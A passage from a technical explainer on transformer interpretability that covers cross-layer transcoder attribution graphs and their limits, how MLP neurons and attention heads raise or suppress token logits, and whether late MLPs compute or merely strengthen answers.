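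Ameisen and colleagues found that some real features write mainly to one or a few layers, others write strongly all the way to the last layer, and most fall somewhere in between.

Researchers can split the edge by output layer, because the feature has a separate output vector for each layer. That would identify the MLP whose output the feature helps to reproduce, but not what that MLP responds to. The MLP in layer 29 might respond to information that layers 21 to 28 have added or strengthened. The CLT only has to match that MLP's output, so it can predict the output from the residual stream at layer 20 and leave out the steps in between.

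A CLT graph can make later MLPs seem less involved than they are. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues compared the CLT with per-layer transcoders, whose features each contribute to the output of only one MLP. The per-layer graph had a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, while the CLT graph placed them all at layer 1. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and the two concepts then reinforced each other over several layers. The CLT graph did not show this exchange.

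The training objective can encourage such shortcuts. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, tested CLTs on a toy model that computes logical functions in known steps. The CLTs replaced chains of several steps with sums of single steps that gave the same result, probably because leaving out intermediate features lowers the penalty on active features. In a one-week project on the same question, the researchers found preliminary evidence that the two kinds of transcoder can imply very different circuits in real language models.

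This bias makes the evidence for the Texas step in Claude 3.5 Haiku more convincing than the evidence for the shortcut. A CLT that favours short paths would tend to hide an intermediate step, yet the Texas features still appeared. The direct path from Dallas could be partly an artefact of the bias.

### How well the graph predicts interventions

The graph describes the replacement model, so its links are only hypotheses about the original. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature in the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72.

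They also made the same changes in the original model and in the replacement model built for a given prompt. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences compounded with each layer, and the sizes of the effects diverged more than their directions. A link between a late feature and the output is therefore probably more reliable than a long chain that begins in an early layer.

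The successful interventions on individual prompts are a less demanding test, because the researchers usually changed whole groups of features, often far beyond their normal activations, and tried several layers before choosing the one with the largest effect. The results support the broad role of a group such as "Texas", but not every edge in the graph or the exact layers it shows.

### What the graphs leave out

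Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter.

The CLTs also missed part of what the MLPs write, with a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent for the 18-layer model and 21.7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Two scores measure how much this matters in a graph. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring the share of input to the important nodes that does not come from errors. One sample graph scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, so 39 per cent of the influence on its output came from error nodes.

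In other graphs, errors hide nearly all of the computation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a scrambled-letter request for malware, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes. The researchers could see features related to refusal but could not trace what had activated them.

*Circuit-Diff* (2026) shows that a graph can look fairly complete even when the features no longer fit the model. The researchers changed one fact at a time with MEMIT, an editing method related to ROME, and kept using the CLT from before the edit. On prompts about the changed fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3, but completeness fell by only about 0.06. The error nodes absorbed most of what the old features could no longer explain. Neither score changed much on prompts about nearby facts.

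Graphs also leave part of attention unexplained. They can show what a head carried from one position to another, but not why it read from that position. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that is active after "(b)" in the list, but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Further investigation found three features that mark the correct option, and interventions showed that they matter, but how attention uses them is still partly a guess.

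Newer tools address part of this problem. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs, now supports an extension by the research group OpenMOSS. The extension adds interpretable attention units and traces what determines which positions they attend to. It works on Qwen3-1.7B and includes a new version of the Dallas graph.

The graph also omits inactive features. If one feature affects the answer by keeping another inactive, the inactive one doesn't appear unless the researchers already suspect its role and add it.

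### Open models and simpler units

Anthropic released code for making these graphs on open models with *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), and several groups have since built their own versions. In the joint report, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues write that the graphs generally make sense but are missing pieces, and in many cases have too many error nodes to trace the important steps. In their tests on GPT-2, CLTs usually gave higher replacement scores than per-layer transcoders, though not dramatically higher.

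One of the replications, Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, shows how features can adjust a set of competing answers. It used a CLT to study how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next number should be greater than 11. One feature was active only for starting years whose last two digits were close to 11, and it lowered the logits of smaller numbers and raised those of larger ones. Other features favoured large numbers whatever the starting year. Another promoted even numbers after an odd year, which doesn't help with the task. Earlier work on the same task had not described such narrow features, and they may partly reflect the pressure on a CLT to keep few features active.

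How closely a replacement model matches the original depends heavily on the test. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model gave the same top token as the original 98.7 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent that Ameisen and colleagues reported. But the 2026 study tested its replacement on its own task prompts, while Ameisen and colleagues left out the predictions their model was most sure of, so the gap doesn't show that the newer transcoders are better.

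Accurate estimates of the MLP writes don't guarantee an accurate model either. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tested transcoders against versions of the original MLPs in which only some neurons are active. The transcoders' reconstruction errors were within the range of the neuron-based versions, but their final predictions had a much higher KL divergence from the original model's. The study also found that many transcoder features closely correspond to single neurons. Ameisen and colleagues had found transcoders far better than neurons, but their neuron baseline simply set weak activations to zero.

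*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeated one of the case studies by Lindsey and colleagues using the model's neurons instead of learned features, and got similar results. Neurons tend to be harder to interpret, but each belongs to a specific layer's MLP, so a circuit of neurons shows directly which layer made each contribution to the residual stream.

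## How MLP and attention outputs raise or lower particular tokens

Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, and only the size of the addition changes from text to text. Researchers can therefore multiply the vector by the unembedding matrix and list the tokens it favours without running the model. In GPT-2-class models, many neurons in the upper layers raise or lower the logits of a recognisable group of tokens, such as years. Attention outputs affect the final prediction much less on average than MLP outputs do, but a few late heads raise or lower the logit of a word that appears in the text.

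### One neuron's effect on a logit

Each neuron has an input vector k_i and an output vector v_i. If x is the normalised residual stream that the MLP reads, the neuron's activation is

a_i = f(k_i · x + b_i)

where b_i is a learned bias and f is a non-linear function. The simplest choice for f is ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smoothed version that lets through slightly negative values. The MLP's write is the sum of all the output vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation, plus a constant vector:

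m = a_1·v_1 + a_2·v_2 + … + a_n·v_n + b

GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP. Because the unembedding is linear, the MLP's direct effect on a logit splits into one term per neuron. With the divisor σ of the final normalisation frozen, neuron i changes the logit of token w by

Δz_w = a_i · (u_w · v_i) / σ

where u_w is the token's row of the unembedding. The dot product u_w · v_i depends only on the weights, so it determines which tokens the neuron favours. The activation determines how strongly it favours them in a particular text.

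If the activation is 3 and the dot product, after division by σ, is 0.4, the neuron adds 1.2 to the token's logit. This multiplies the token's unnormalised probability (the exponential of its logit) by e^1.2, or about 3.3. If no other logit changes, a probability of 10 per cent rises to 27 per cent, and one of 50 per cent rises to 77 per cent.

Like any direct effect, this leaves out what later layers do with the neuron's output. Many newer models, including the Llama and Qwen families, use gated MLPs, in which a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers and can be strongly negative, so the same neuron can raise the logits of a group of tokens in one text and lower them in another.

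### What activates a neuron

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, describe each neuron's input vector as a key that matches some pattern in the text, and its output vector as a value that the MLP adds when the key matches. They studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 neurons per layer. For ten random neurons in each layer, they collected the 25 sentence beginnings that activated the neuron most strongly and asked graduate students to look for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25.

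The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and between 65 and 80 per cent of the sentence beginnings fitted a pattern. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow. For example, one neuron in layer 1 responded to text ending in the word "substitutes". In layers 10 to 16, the patterns were more often semantic, such as passages that were all about television shows but shared no wording. A test on 1,600 neurons supports this difference without relying on the students' judgement. Deleting the last word of the text changed the activation less in the upper layers than in the lower ones.

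A neuron's 25 strongest examples may not be typical of what it does. Between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's neurons were active at a typical position, so an average neuron is active on a large share of text, most of which may not fit the pattern.

Geva and colleagues then checked whether a neuron's output vector predicts what follows the text that activates it. For each neuron, they checked whether the token with the highest score under the output vector was the actual next word in the neuron's strongest example. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the match rate rose, reaching 3.5 per cent, compared with 0.0004 per cent for a random guess.

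Even at the peak, more than 96 per cent of neurons failed the test. But the test is strict, because it uses a single text and requires the exact word. A neuron that gives high probability to all the days of the week would fail if its top token was "Monday" and the text continued with "Tuesday". The match was better among the 100 neurons that gave the most probability to a single token, 97 of which were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, that token was the next word in at least one of the neuron's 50 strongest examples. The top token of one neuron in layer 15 was "part", which came next in 92 per cent of its examples, after phrases like "owing in large".

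### Adding up hundreds of neurons

A layer's prediction rarely comes from one neuron. Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding to the full output of each MLP layer and found that, in at least 68 per cent of cases at every layer, the top token differed from the top token of every neuron in that layer. When a neuron's top token matched the layer's, it was a common word such as "the" or "of" 60 per cent of the time.

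The write then combines with what the stream already contains. When an MLP changed the stream's top token, the new top token was rarely the one that the MLP's own write ranked first, and was usually a third token. In a made-up example, the stream gives "people" a logit of 3.0, "same" 2.5 and "first" 0, and the MLP adds −1.0, +0.5 and +2.0 to them. "People" has the highest logit in the stream and "first" gets the largest increase from the MLP, but "same" has the highest total, at 3.0 compared with 2.0 for each of the others.

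In 66 of 100 cases where the last layer's MLP changed the top token, the new token was a word with a distant meaning, such as a change from "people" to "same". In the other 34, it was a related word, such as a change from "later" to "earlier". Geva and colleagues suggested that an MLP might work by ruling out the leading token, leaving the next best candidate on top.

### The concepts in the output vectors

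Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) tested that idea in a follow-up study, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They first took ten random neurons per layer from the same 16-layer model and from the 12-layer GPT-2. For each neuron, graduate students examined the 30 tokens that its output vector raised most and marked any concept that at least four of those tokens shared. One GPT-2 neuron, for example, raised "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda".

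The table shows the share of top tokens that fitted a concept. The figures for neurons and whole writes exclude groups of function words and punctuation.

| Vectors examined | 16-layer model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output vectors of single neurons | 55.1% | 36.7% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Whole MLP writes | 19.7% | 11.8% |

The random vectors show how easily people find patterns in lists of words. In the 16-layer model, all the concepts found in random vectors were groups of names, which make up much of its vocabulary. In GPT-2, 24.9 per cent of the top tokens for the neurons' output vectors fitted a semantic concept, against 4 per cent for random vectors. So the output vectors group related words, but the students could identify no concept for most of the top tokens in GPT-2.

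An MLP layer's full output was harder to interpret than a single neuron's contribution, as expected for a sum of hundreds of vectors. The concepts appeared at every depth, whereas the earlier study found matches with the next word only in the upper layers. A neuron in a lower layer can therefore raise the scores of a group of related words even when those words are unlikely to come next.

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from the same sum over neurons. If the conclusion in its title is right, training a sparse dictionary to learn features, rather than using the neurons themselves, may add less than the method's popularity suggests.

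### Promotion and elimination

An MLP can make a token the top prediction by raising its logit or by lowering the logits of other tokens. To compare these effects, Geva and colleagues ran 2,000 sentences through the 16-layer model and a 24-layer GPT-2. At each MLP, they selected the ten neurons that added the longest vectors. They then examined events in which an MLP moved the model's eventual answer to the top, where it stayed, and events in which an MLP pushed the leading token off the top. The table shows how much the ten neurons changed the logit of the promoted or displaced token, averaged over the events.

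| Model and event | Highest | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, token reaches the top | +8.5 | +1.3 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2, token loses the top | +4.0 | +0.1 | −3.6 |
| 16-layer model, token reaches the top | +1.2 | below +0.01 | −0.8 |
| 16-layer model, token loses the top | +0.5 | −0.01 | −0.5 |

Geva and colleagues found that when a token became the top prediction, at least one neuron had strongly raised its score. For tokens that lost the top position, the average change in score was close to zero, so these tokens seemed to fall because others rose. They concluded that MLPs build predictions mainly by promoting tokens.

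The figures are compatible with more elimination than that, because they are raw logit changes, and a change common to all tokens has no effect on the probabilities. If GPT-2's ten neurons raised the average token by 0.7, the winners would rise by 0.6 relative to the average and the losers would fall by 0.6, so promotion and elimination would be equal. The ten neurons are also a tiny part of the layer, and thousands of smaller negative contributions could add up.

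The claim holds least well in the late layers. In the last two layers of GPT-2 and the last three of the other model, some of the ten neurons strongly lowered the leading token. Geva and colleagues traced these extreme changes to fewer than 2 per cent of neurons, which were mostly active when the next token was easy to predict or the text had just begun.

### Using the neurons to change or predict the output

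If an output vector's top tokens describe what a neuron does, activating the neuron should make such tokens more frequent. Geva and colleagues hand-picked ten neurons whose top tokens were words like "safe" and "thank", and fixed their activations at 3 while GPT-2 continued 1,225 prompts that tend to produce toxic text. Perspective API, an automatic rating service, classed 58.5 per cent of the normal continuations as toxic, compared with 30.8 per cent of those generated with the ten activations fixed.

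A second set of ten mostly harmless neurons, which the researchers chose with the rating service, reduced the share only to 52.7 per cent, so the drop depends on which neurons they activated. The intervention also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 21.7 to 25.3. The experiment shows that the token list is a fair guide to what happens when someone forces a neuron on, but not that GPT-2 uses these neurons to avoid toxic language.

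The other test used neurons to decide when the 16-layer model could stop early. At each layer, a simple rule compared the most strongly active neurons with those from past examples in which the top token had already settled. When the rule stopped the model, the current top token matched the model's final one 94.1 per cent of the time, and stopping early saved 3.2 layers on average. Classifiers trained on the residual stream did about equally well, with 94.4 per cent accuracy and 3.0 layers saved. The active neurons are therefore about as good as the residual stream for telling whether the top token has settled, but this doesn't show that they caused it to settle.

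### Prediction and suppression neurons

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found a way to classify neurons without anyone reading word lists. For each neuron, they calculated the effect of its output vector on every token in the vocabulary and examined the shape of that distribution. If e_w is the effect on token w, with average μ and standard deviation s, two numbers describe the shape:

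skew = average of ((e_w − μ) / s)³

kurtosis = average of ((e_w − μ) / s)⁴

A bell curve has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. If a neuron adds 1 to the logits of 1 per cent of tokens and leaves the rest unchanged, its effects on the logits have a kurtosis of about 98, because nearly all the variation comes from a few tokens, and a skew of about 9.8. If the neuron subtracts 1 from the same tokens instead, the kurtosis stays the same but the skew becomes about −9.8.

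A prediction neuron strongly raises a small set of tokens, so its effects across the vocabulary have high kurtosis and positive skew. One in GPT-2 Medium raises the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which usually stand for years. A suppression neuron strongly lowers a small set of tokens, so its effects have high kurtosis and negative skew. One of these lowers tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. Gurnee and colleagues also describe partition neurons, which divide most of the vocabulary into two groups and have high variance. One raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that don't, which largely separates new words from continuations of the current one.

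These definitions use only the weights, so researchers can apply them to every neuron in a model. A neuron can fit one of them even if the tokens it affects have nothing in common, or if it is never strongly active. A few late neurons barely change the relative logits and instead affect the output through the final normalisation.

The pattern was nearly the same in five GPT-2 Medium models trained from different random starting points, with prediction neurons increasingly common after the middle of the network and suppression neurons predominating at the very end. GPT-2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, which could have produced the pattern, but five Pythia models with separate matrices, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters, showed largely the same pattern. Gurnee and colleagues therefore amend the claim about promotion to say that late MLPs both promote and suppress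 tokens. This fits the strong negative changes that the earlier study found in the last layers.

Suppression neurons are far more active when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. For example, a neuron that lowers the logits of years tends to be active just before a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it responds when a year is plausible but not certain. If prediction neurons add 3.0 to the logits of years and suppression neurons subtract 1.0, those logits still rise by 2.0. Several neurons with partly independent errors could together give a better estimate than any one alone. The evidence is a correlation between activations and next tokens, so it doesn't show that predictions would be worse without the suppression neurons.

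The same study looked for neurons that respond to the same inputs in separately trained models. Only 1 to 5 per cent did, and almost all of those in the later layers were prediction, suppression or partition neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that setting such shared neurons to zero changed the model's predictions much more than setting other neurons to zero. But the shared neurons in early layers seemed especially important, so this result is not specific evidence that the late ones matter.

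### The angle between a write and the prediction

The same unembedding test can compare MLPs with attention. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) passed each MLP and attention output through the final normalisation and unembedding, and measured the angle between the resulting vector and the model's final logits. At 90 degrees, this vector has no component in the direction of the final logits. At 85 degrees, about 9 per cent of its length lies in that direction, and at 55 degrees, about 57 per cent.

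Oskin trained nine models similar in size to GPT-2 Small, each with 12 layers and 125 million parameters. The results come from the five that were usable. The attention writes were 75 to 96 degrees from the final logits at every layer. The MLP writes were about 85 degrees from the final logits through most of the network, then fell to about 55 degrees over the last four layers.

Both figures are less informative than they look. In a high-dimensional space, two unrelated directions are usually close to 90 degrees apart, so an angle of 85 degrees doesn't by itself show that the model keeps a write away from the prediction. Oskin also compares each write with final logits that include it. If three equally long writes were at right angles to each other, each would be about 55 degrees from their sum. A late MLP can therefore get a smaller angle just by writing a longer vector, as late MLPs tended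 to do in the models Lombardo and colleagues studied.

Oskin got better evidence by splitting the logit of the model's top token into the direct effects of all the components. The last few MLPs supplied almost all of the logit, including about a third from the final MLP. Attention and the embedding supplied almost nothing. Each late MLP also raised other tokens, but these were largely different for each MLP, so their contributions mostly cancelled out, while the contributions to the top token added up.

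### Rotating what attention reads

Oskin argues that we should expect attention to have little direct effect on the logits. A head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, which carry the information the head takes from each position. If the value vectors contained next-token predictions for their own positions, averaging them would mix those predictions into the model's prediction at the current position.

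To test this, he rotated every head's value vectors by 10 degrees towards the directions that the unembedding reads, let attention average them as usual, and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. This rotation worsened its predictions 64 times as much as random rotations of the same size. At 20 degrees, it worsened them 84 times as much.

As a control, he repeated both rotations without the averaging, so each position kept its own rotated value. The ratio fell to 1.05 at 10 degrees and 1.14 at 20 degrees. The extra damage therefore seems to come from mixing positions, not simply from moving vectors in a sensitive direction.

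The control may have a weakness. In the main test, the ratio fell to 16 at 40 degrees, and Oskin attributes this to such a large rotation harming the model in any direction. Stopping attention from averaging is also a severe change, and it might damage the model so much that the direction of the rotation hardly matters. Oskin treats the protective role of these directions as an inference from the measurement.

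This account doesn't directly explain the MLPs either. MLPs don't mix positions, yet in layers 1 to 7 their outputs were about as far from the final logits as attention's, at an average of 84.5 degrees compared with 84.9. Oskin suggests this is because MLPs share a workspace with attention, which needs that workspace to be away from the logits.

### Adding the answer or turning the stream

Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, but this addition could either supply new content or turn existing content towards the answer. Suppose the stream has two dimensions, the unembedding reads only the first, and the stream is (0, 1) before the last layers. The layers could turn this vector onto the first dimension by adding (1, −1), which gives (1, 0) and removes the old content. Or they could supply the answer as new content by adding (1, 0), which gives (1, 1) and makes the vector longer.

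Oskin looked for the single rotation that best maps the residual stream at layer 8 onto the stream at layer 11. It accounted for only 38 per cent of the change. About 64 per cent of the later state was content that the rotation could not supply, and the stream grew to 1.74 times its length, which no rotation can do. When he inserted a known rotation into a network as a check, the method recovered it fully. This suggests that the late layers in these models mostly add the answer rather than produce it by rotating earlier content.

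New content in this sense can still depend on information that earlier layers wrote. For example, a neuron might respond to the combination of "Texas" and "capital" in the residual stream and write a vector in a new direction that raises "Austin". The result also comes from small models with 12 layers, where the last four are a third of the network. The change may take up a different share of a deeper model.

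### Attention heads that copy a name

Some attention heads directly raise or lower the logits of particular tokens. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 Small predicts who receives an object. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the text ends just after "John gave a drink to". The model gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John". Across many such sentences, the correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's.

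Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names. They let this change reach the logits only along paths that avoid other attention heads. These paths can pass through later MLPs, so the method measures slightly more than the direct effect. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 contributed most to the right name, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. Wang and colleagues call these name-mover heads.

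At the last position, the name-mover heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the name that the model should output. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 reduce their attention to the repeated name. The name movers copy the name they attend to. To test this, the residual stream at a name was passed through the matrices that determine what a name mover writes, and then through the unembedding. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

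When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the gap between the names fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over. The researchers mostly did not examine the MLPs. Disabling any single MLP after the first did little harm, but disabling all of them left the model unable to do the task. The MLPs are therefore necessary in some way, even though attention writes the name.

### Attention heads that suppress a repeated word

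Two heads in the same study, 10.7 and 11.10, lowered the logits of the names they attended to. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what head 10.7 does on ordinary text. Given the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier layers favour "love" as the next word because it has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and writes a vector that lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

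The head's weights support this account for most of the vocabulary. McDougall and colleagues found that when the stream at the current position points towards one token, the weights make the head attend most strongly to an earlier copy of that token for 95.72 per cent of the vocabulary. In 84.70 per cent of cases, the token the head attends to is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. On real web text, this was true at 78.24 per cent of the positions where the head attended strongly to something.

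When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9 per cent of its direct effect on the output remained, measured by KL divergence. Most of the head's effect on prediction error came directly through the logits rather than through later components. Like a suppression neuron, the head mainly lowers a token that is already likely. The researchers also found similar heads in GPT-2 Medium and weaker signs of copy suppression in Pythia.

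These heads can exist even if attention outputs are nearly at right angles to the final logits on average. Oskin measured the angle for the combined output of all the heads in a layer, and layer 10 of GPT-2 Small contains both a head that copies names and one that suppresses them, so their effects can partly cancel. The angle also covers the whole vocabulary, while a name mover may matter for only one or two tokens, and only when the next word already appears in the text.

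## Whether late MLPs compute the answer or strengthen it

By the time the late MLPs run, attention has usually brought the relevant information to the last token of the prompt. The late MLPs could compute an answer that isn't yet the leading prediction in the residual stream, or they could strengthen one that already is. Experiments have found both. When a model does arithmetic or answers in a particular language, MLPs in the later layers combine pieces of information that attention has brought together. When the answer is already in the prompt, these MLPs matter much less.

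The disagreement is about how close the residual stream at the last token is to an answer before the late MLPs add to it. For the prompt "The capital of France is", "Paris" may already have a higher logit than "Rome" at that point, in which case late MLPs that raise "Paris" further are strengthening the answer. If the stream holds only "France" and "capital", and the MLPs' output moves "Paris" above "Rome", they are computing the answer.

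Activation patching can separate these cases if researchers also hold the late MLPs fixed. They would run the model on the France prompt, replace the attention outputs with those from the same prompt about Germany, and keep the late MLPs' outputs at their France values. If those MLPs normally just strengthen the answer, the logit of "Berlin" should rise relative to "Paris" even with their outputs fixed. If they compute the answer, "Berlin" should gain little until their outputs can change too.

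The model's top answer alone doesn't show whether late MLPs compute the answer or strengthen it. Suppose attention adds 1.0 to the logit of the right capital and the late MLPs add another 3.0. If researchers change the prompt from France to Germany but keep the MLP outputs from the France prompt, attention adds 1.0 to "Berlin" while the MLPs still add 3.0 to "Paris". The model answers "Paris", which looks like evidence that the MLPs compute the answer, even though here they only strengthen it. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing logits, or by replacing the MLP outputs with an average that favours neither city.

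### Arithmetic

Arithmetic is a good test because the answer to a question like "What is the product of 11 and 17?" is neither of the numbers that attention can copy. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, ran pairs of questions that differed only in their numbers. They copied the output of one MLP or attention layer, at one position, from one question into the other and measured how far the prediction shifted:

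IE = ½ · [(P\*(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − P\*(r′)) / P\*(r′)]

Here r is the result of the question they copied from and r′ is the result of the question they copied into. P is the normal probability and P\* is the probability after the patch. A patch that doubles the probability of r and halves that of r′ scores 1.

In the 28-layer GPT-J, the first MLP had a large effect at the positions of the two numbers. At the last token, the largest effects came from attention in layers 11 to 18 and from MLPs around layer 20. This suggests that attention carries the numbers to the last token and the MLPs there compute the result, but those MLPs might instead only pass the numbers on.

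To check this, Stolfo and colleagues used pairs of problems with the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Patching a component that carries the result should change almost nothing, while patching one that carries the input numbers should still disturb the prediction. The table gives the share of the total MLP effect, on a log scale, that came from MLPs in the second half of the network at the last token.

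| Model | Different results | Same result |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 43.2% | 5.8% |
| GPT-J | 40.2% | 4.4% |
| LLaMA 7B | 36.1% | 7.5% |
| Goat (LLaMA 7B trained on arithmetic) | 33.5% | 7.4% |

The formula may cause part of this drop. When r and r′ are the same number, the score reduces to (x − 1)² / (2x), where x is P\*(r) / P(r). A patch that raises the probability by 20 per cent then scores 0.017, whereas in the main experiment a 20 per cent rise in the probability of r and a 20 per cent fall in that of r′ score 0.225. The reduced formula shrinks small effects far more than large ones, so the later MLPs would lose some of their share if each had a smaller effect than the first MLP.

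The location of the effect also changed, which the formula can't easily explain. At the last token, the MLPs in layers 19 and 20 mattered most when the results differed, and those in layers 14 to 18 mattered most when the result was the same. The effect of attention peaked at layer 13 in both cases. This fits the idea that attention delivers the numbers, the next few MLPs process them, and the MLPs in layers 19 and 20 write the result.

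Training a model to do harder sums strengthened the same pattern. GPT-J got fewer than 10 per cent of questions with three numbers right, so the researchers trained the smaller Pythia 2.8B on such questions until it reached about 40 per cent. Training raised the later MLPs' share of the effect at the last token from 13.5 to 24.7 per cent. The share fell to 13.6 per cent when the two questions being compared had the same answer, a smaller drop than for questions with two numbers.

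Layers 19 and 20 of GPT-J lie just before the last quarter of the network, so this is better evidence about MLPs after the middle than about the very last ones. *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation* (2024) gives a hint about the last ones in a 32-layer model. It compares what each MLP reads and writes with the embeddings of number tokens. Similarity to the two numbers in the question rose sharply in layers 12 to 17. In one example whose answer was 7, the MLPs in layers 17, 19, 20 and 21 favoured 3, 4, 6 and 1, and those in layers 22, 23, 25 and 27 then favoured 7. If the similarities reflect what the writes do, the MLP in layer 22 computed the answer to this sum and those in layers 25 and 27 strengthened it. But a similarity between vectors doesn't show that a write affected the output.

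### A reusable update for capital cities

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found an MLP output that turns the name of a country into the name of its capital. They gave GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, a solved example about the capital of France, then asked for the capital of Poland. Under the logit lens, the top token was "Poland" at layer 18, and the MLP in layer 19 changed it to "Warsaw". They saw similar switches from subject to answer in models from GPT-2 Small to the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, typically about two thirds of the way through the network.

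Merullo and colleagues then took the MLP output from the Poland question and inserted it into the model's processing of prompts unrelated to capitals. Given a prompt such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", the model normally predicts "China" again. When they replaced the MLP outputs in layers 18 to 23 with the saved vector, "Beijing" became the top prediction. Similarly, in older word embeddings, the vector from "Poland" to "Warsaw" is roughly the same as the vector from "China" to "Beijing".

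Across all the countries, the right capital rose on average from about 10th place to 3rd and became the top token in 21.3 per cent of cases. The vector for capitals had no real effect on about 37 per cent of countries, and in other cases it led to the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. A similar vector for capitalising a word put the right word first in 53.5 per cent of cases, and one for the past tense of a verb did so in 7.8 per cent.

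The inserted vector is the same for every country, so it can't contain the choice between Beijing and Warsaw. In this made-up example, it lowers every country's logit by 2.0 and raises every capital's by 2.0. Its effect still looks like computing, because it replaces a country with a city that the model wasn't about to output.

| Token | China prompt, before | China prompt, after | Poland prompt, before | Poland prompt, after |
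|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.0 | 3.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Poland | 0 | −2.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Beijing | 2.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Warsaw | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

Adding the same vector gives the right answer both times because the stream for "China" already favours Beijing over Warsaw. In the real experiment, the last six MLPs all wrote fixed vectors, so apart from the stream itself, only the attention layers after the first inserted vector could respond to the country. The late MLPs therefore supplied the instruction to output a capital, while the stream or late attention supplied the particular city. Judged by whether Paris already ranks above Rome, this is closer to strengthening the answer than to computing it, even though the top token changes.

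In an ordinary run, the late MLPs could still write something different for each country, and the modest success rate is consistent with that. Merullo and colleagues also seemed to need several MLPs at once to get the effect, and they found it only for one-to-one relations between subjects and answers. In GPT-J, the same procedure worked well for capitalisation but less well for capital cities and past tenses.

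### Choosing the language of a word

The clearest evidence that late MLPs compute something comes from a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-VL-8B, whose language model has 36 layers, numbered from 0. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B coloured shapes and asked, in English, German, French or Chinese, which shape had a given colour. A harder version used drawings of sixteen kinds of object.

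Attention brings the concept and the language to the last token separately. A group of 32 heads attends to the relevant part of the image. When the researchers applied the logit lens to the heads' combined output, the top word was always English or Chinese, even when the question was in German or French. They then replaced these heads' outputs with those from a run with a different image and language. The model named the other image's shape in 82.0 per cent of cases, but the language of its answer never changed.

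A different group of 16 heads, in layers 19 to 35, carries the language. When the model was shown a circle and was answering in German, patching these heads from a run about a square in French changed the answer to "cercle", the French word for "circle". Neither run would have produced that word, and if the heads carried a finished word, the answer would have become the French word for "square". Patches of this kind changed only the language in 95.3 per cent of cases for shapes and 87.6 per cent for objects.

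To find out which components combine the language with the concept, Gandikota and colleagues repeated the patch while holding other parts of the model at their original values.

| Held at original values | Language changed, shapes | Language changed, objects |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.3% | 87.6% |
| MLPs in layers 33 to 35 | 0.9% | 5.0% |
| MLPs in layers 28 to 32 | 10.7% | 4.4% |
| Other attention heads in layers 33 to 35 | 91.3% | 79.7% |

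The late MLPs are clearly essential, and the step isn't confined to the last three. Holding either group of MLPs fixed nearly always blocks the change, so the two groups probably work in sequence or both have to push in the same direction. However, the held MLPs still support the German word, so these results alone can't rule out that the stream already favoured "cercle" and their old outputs outweighed it.

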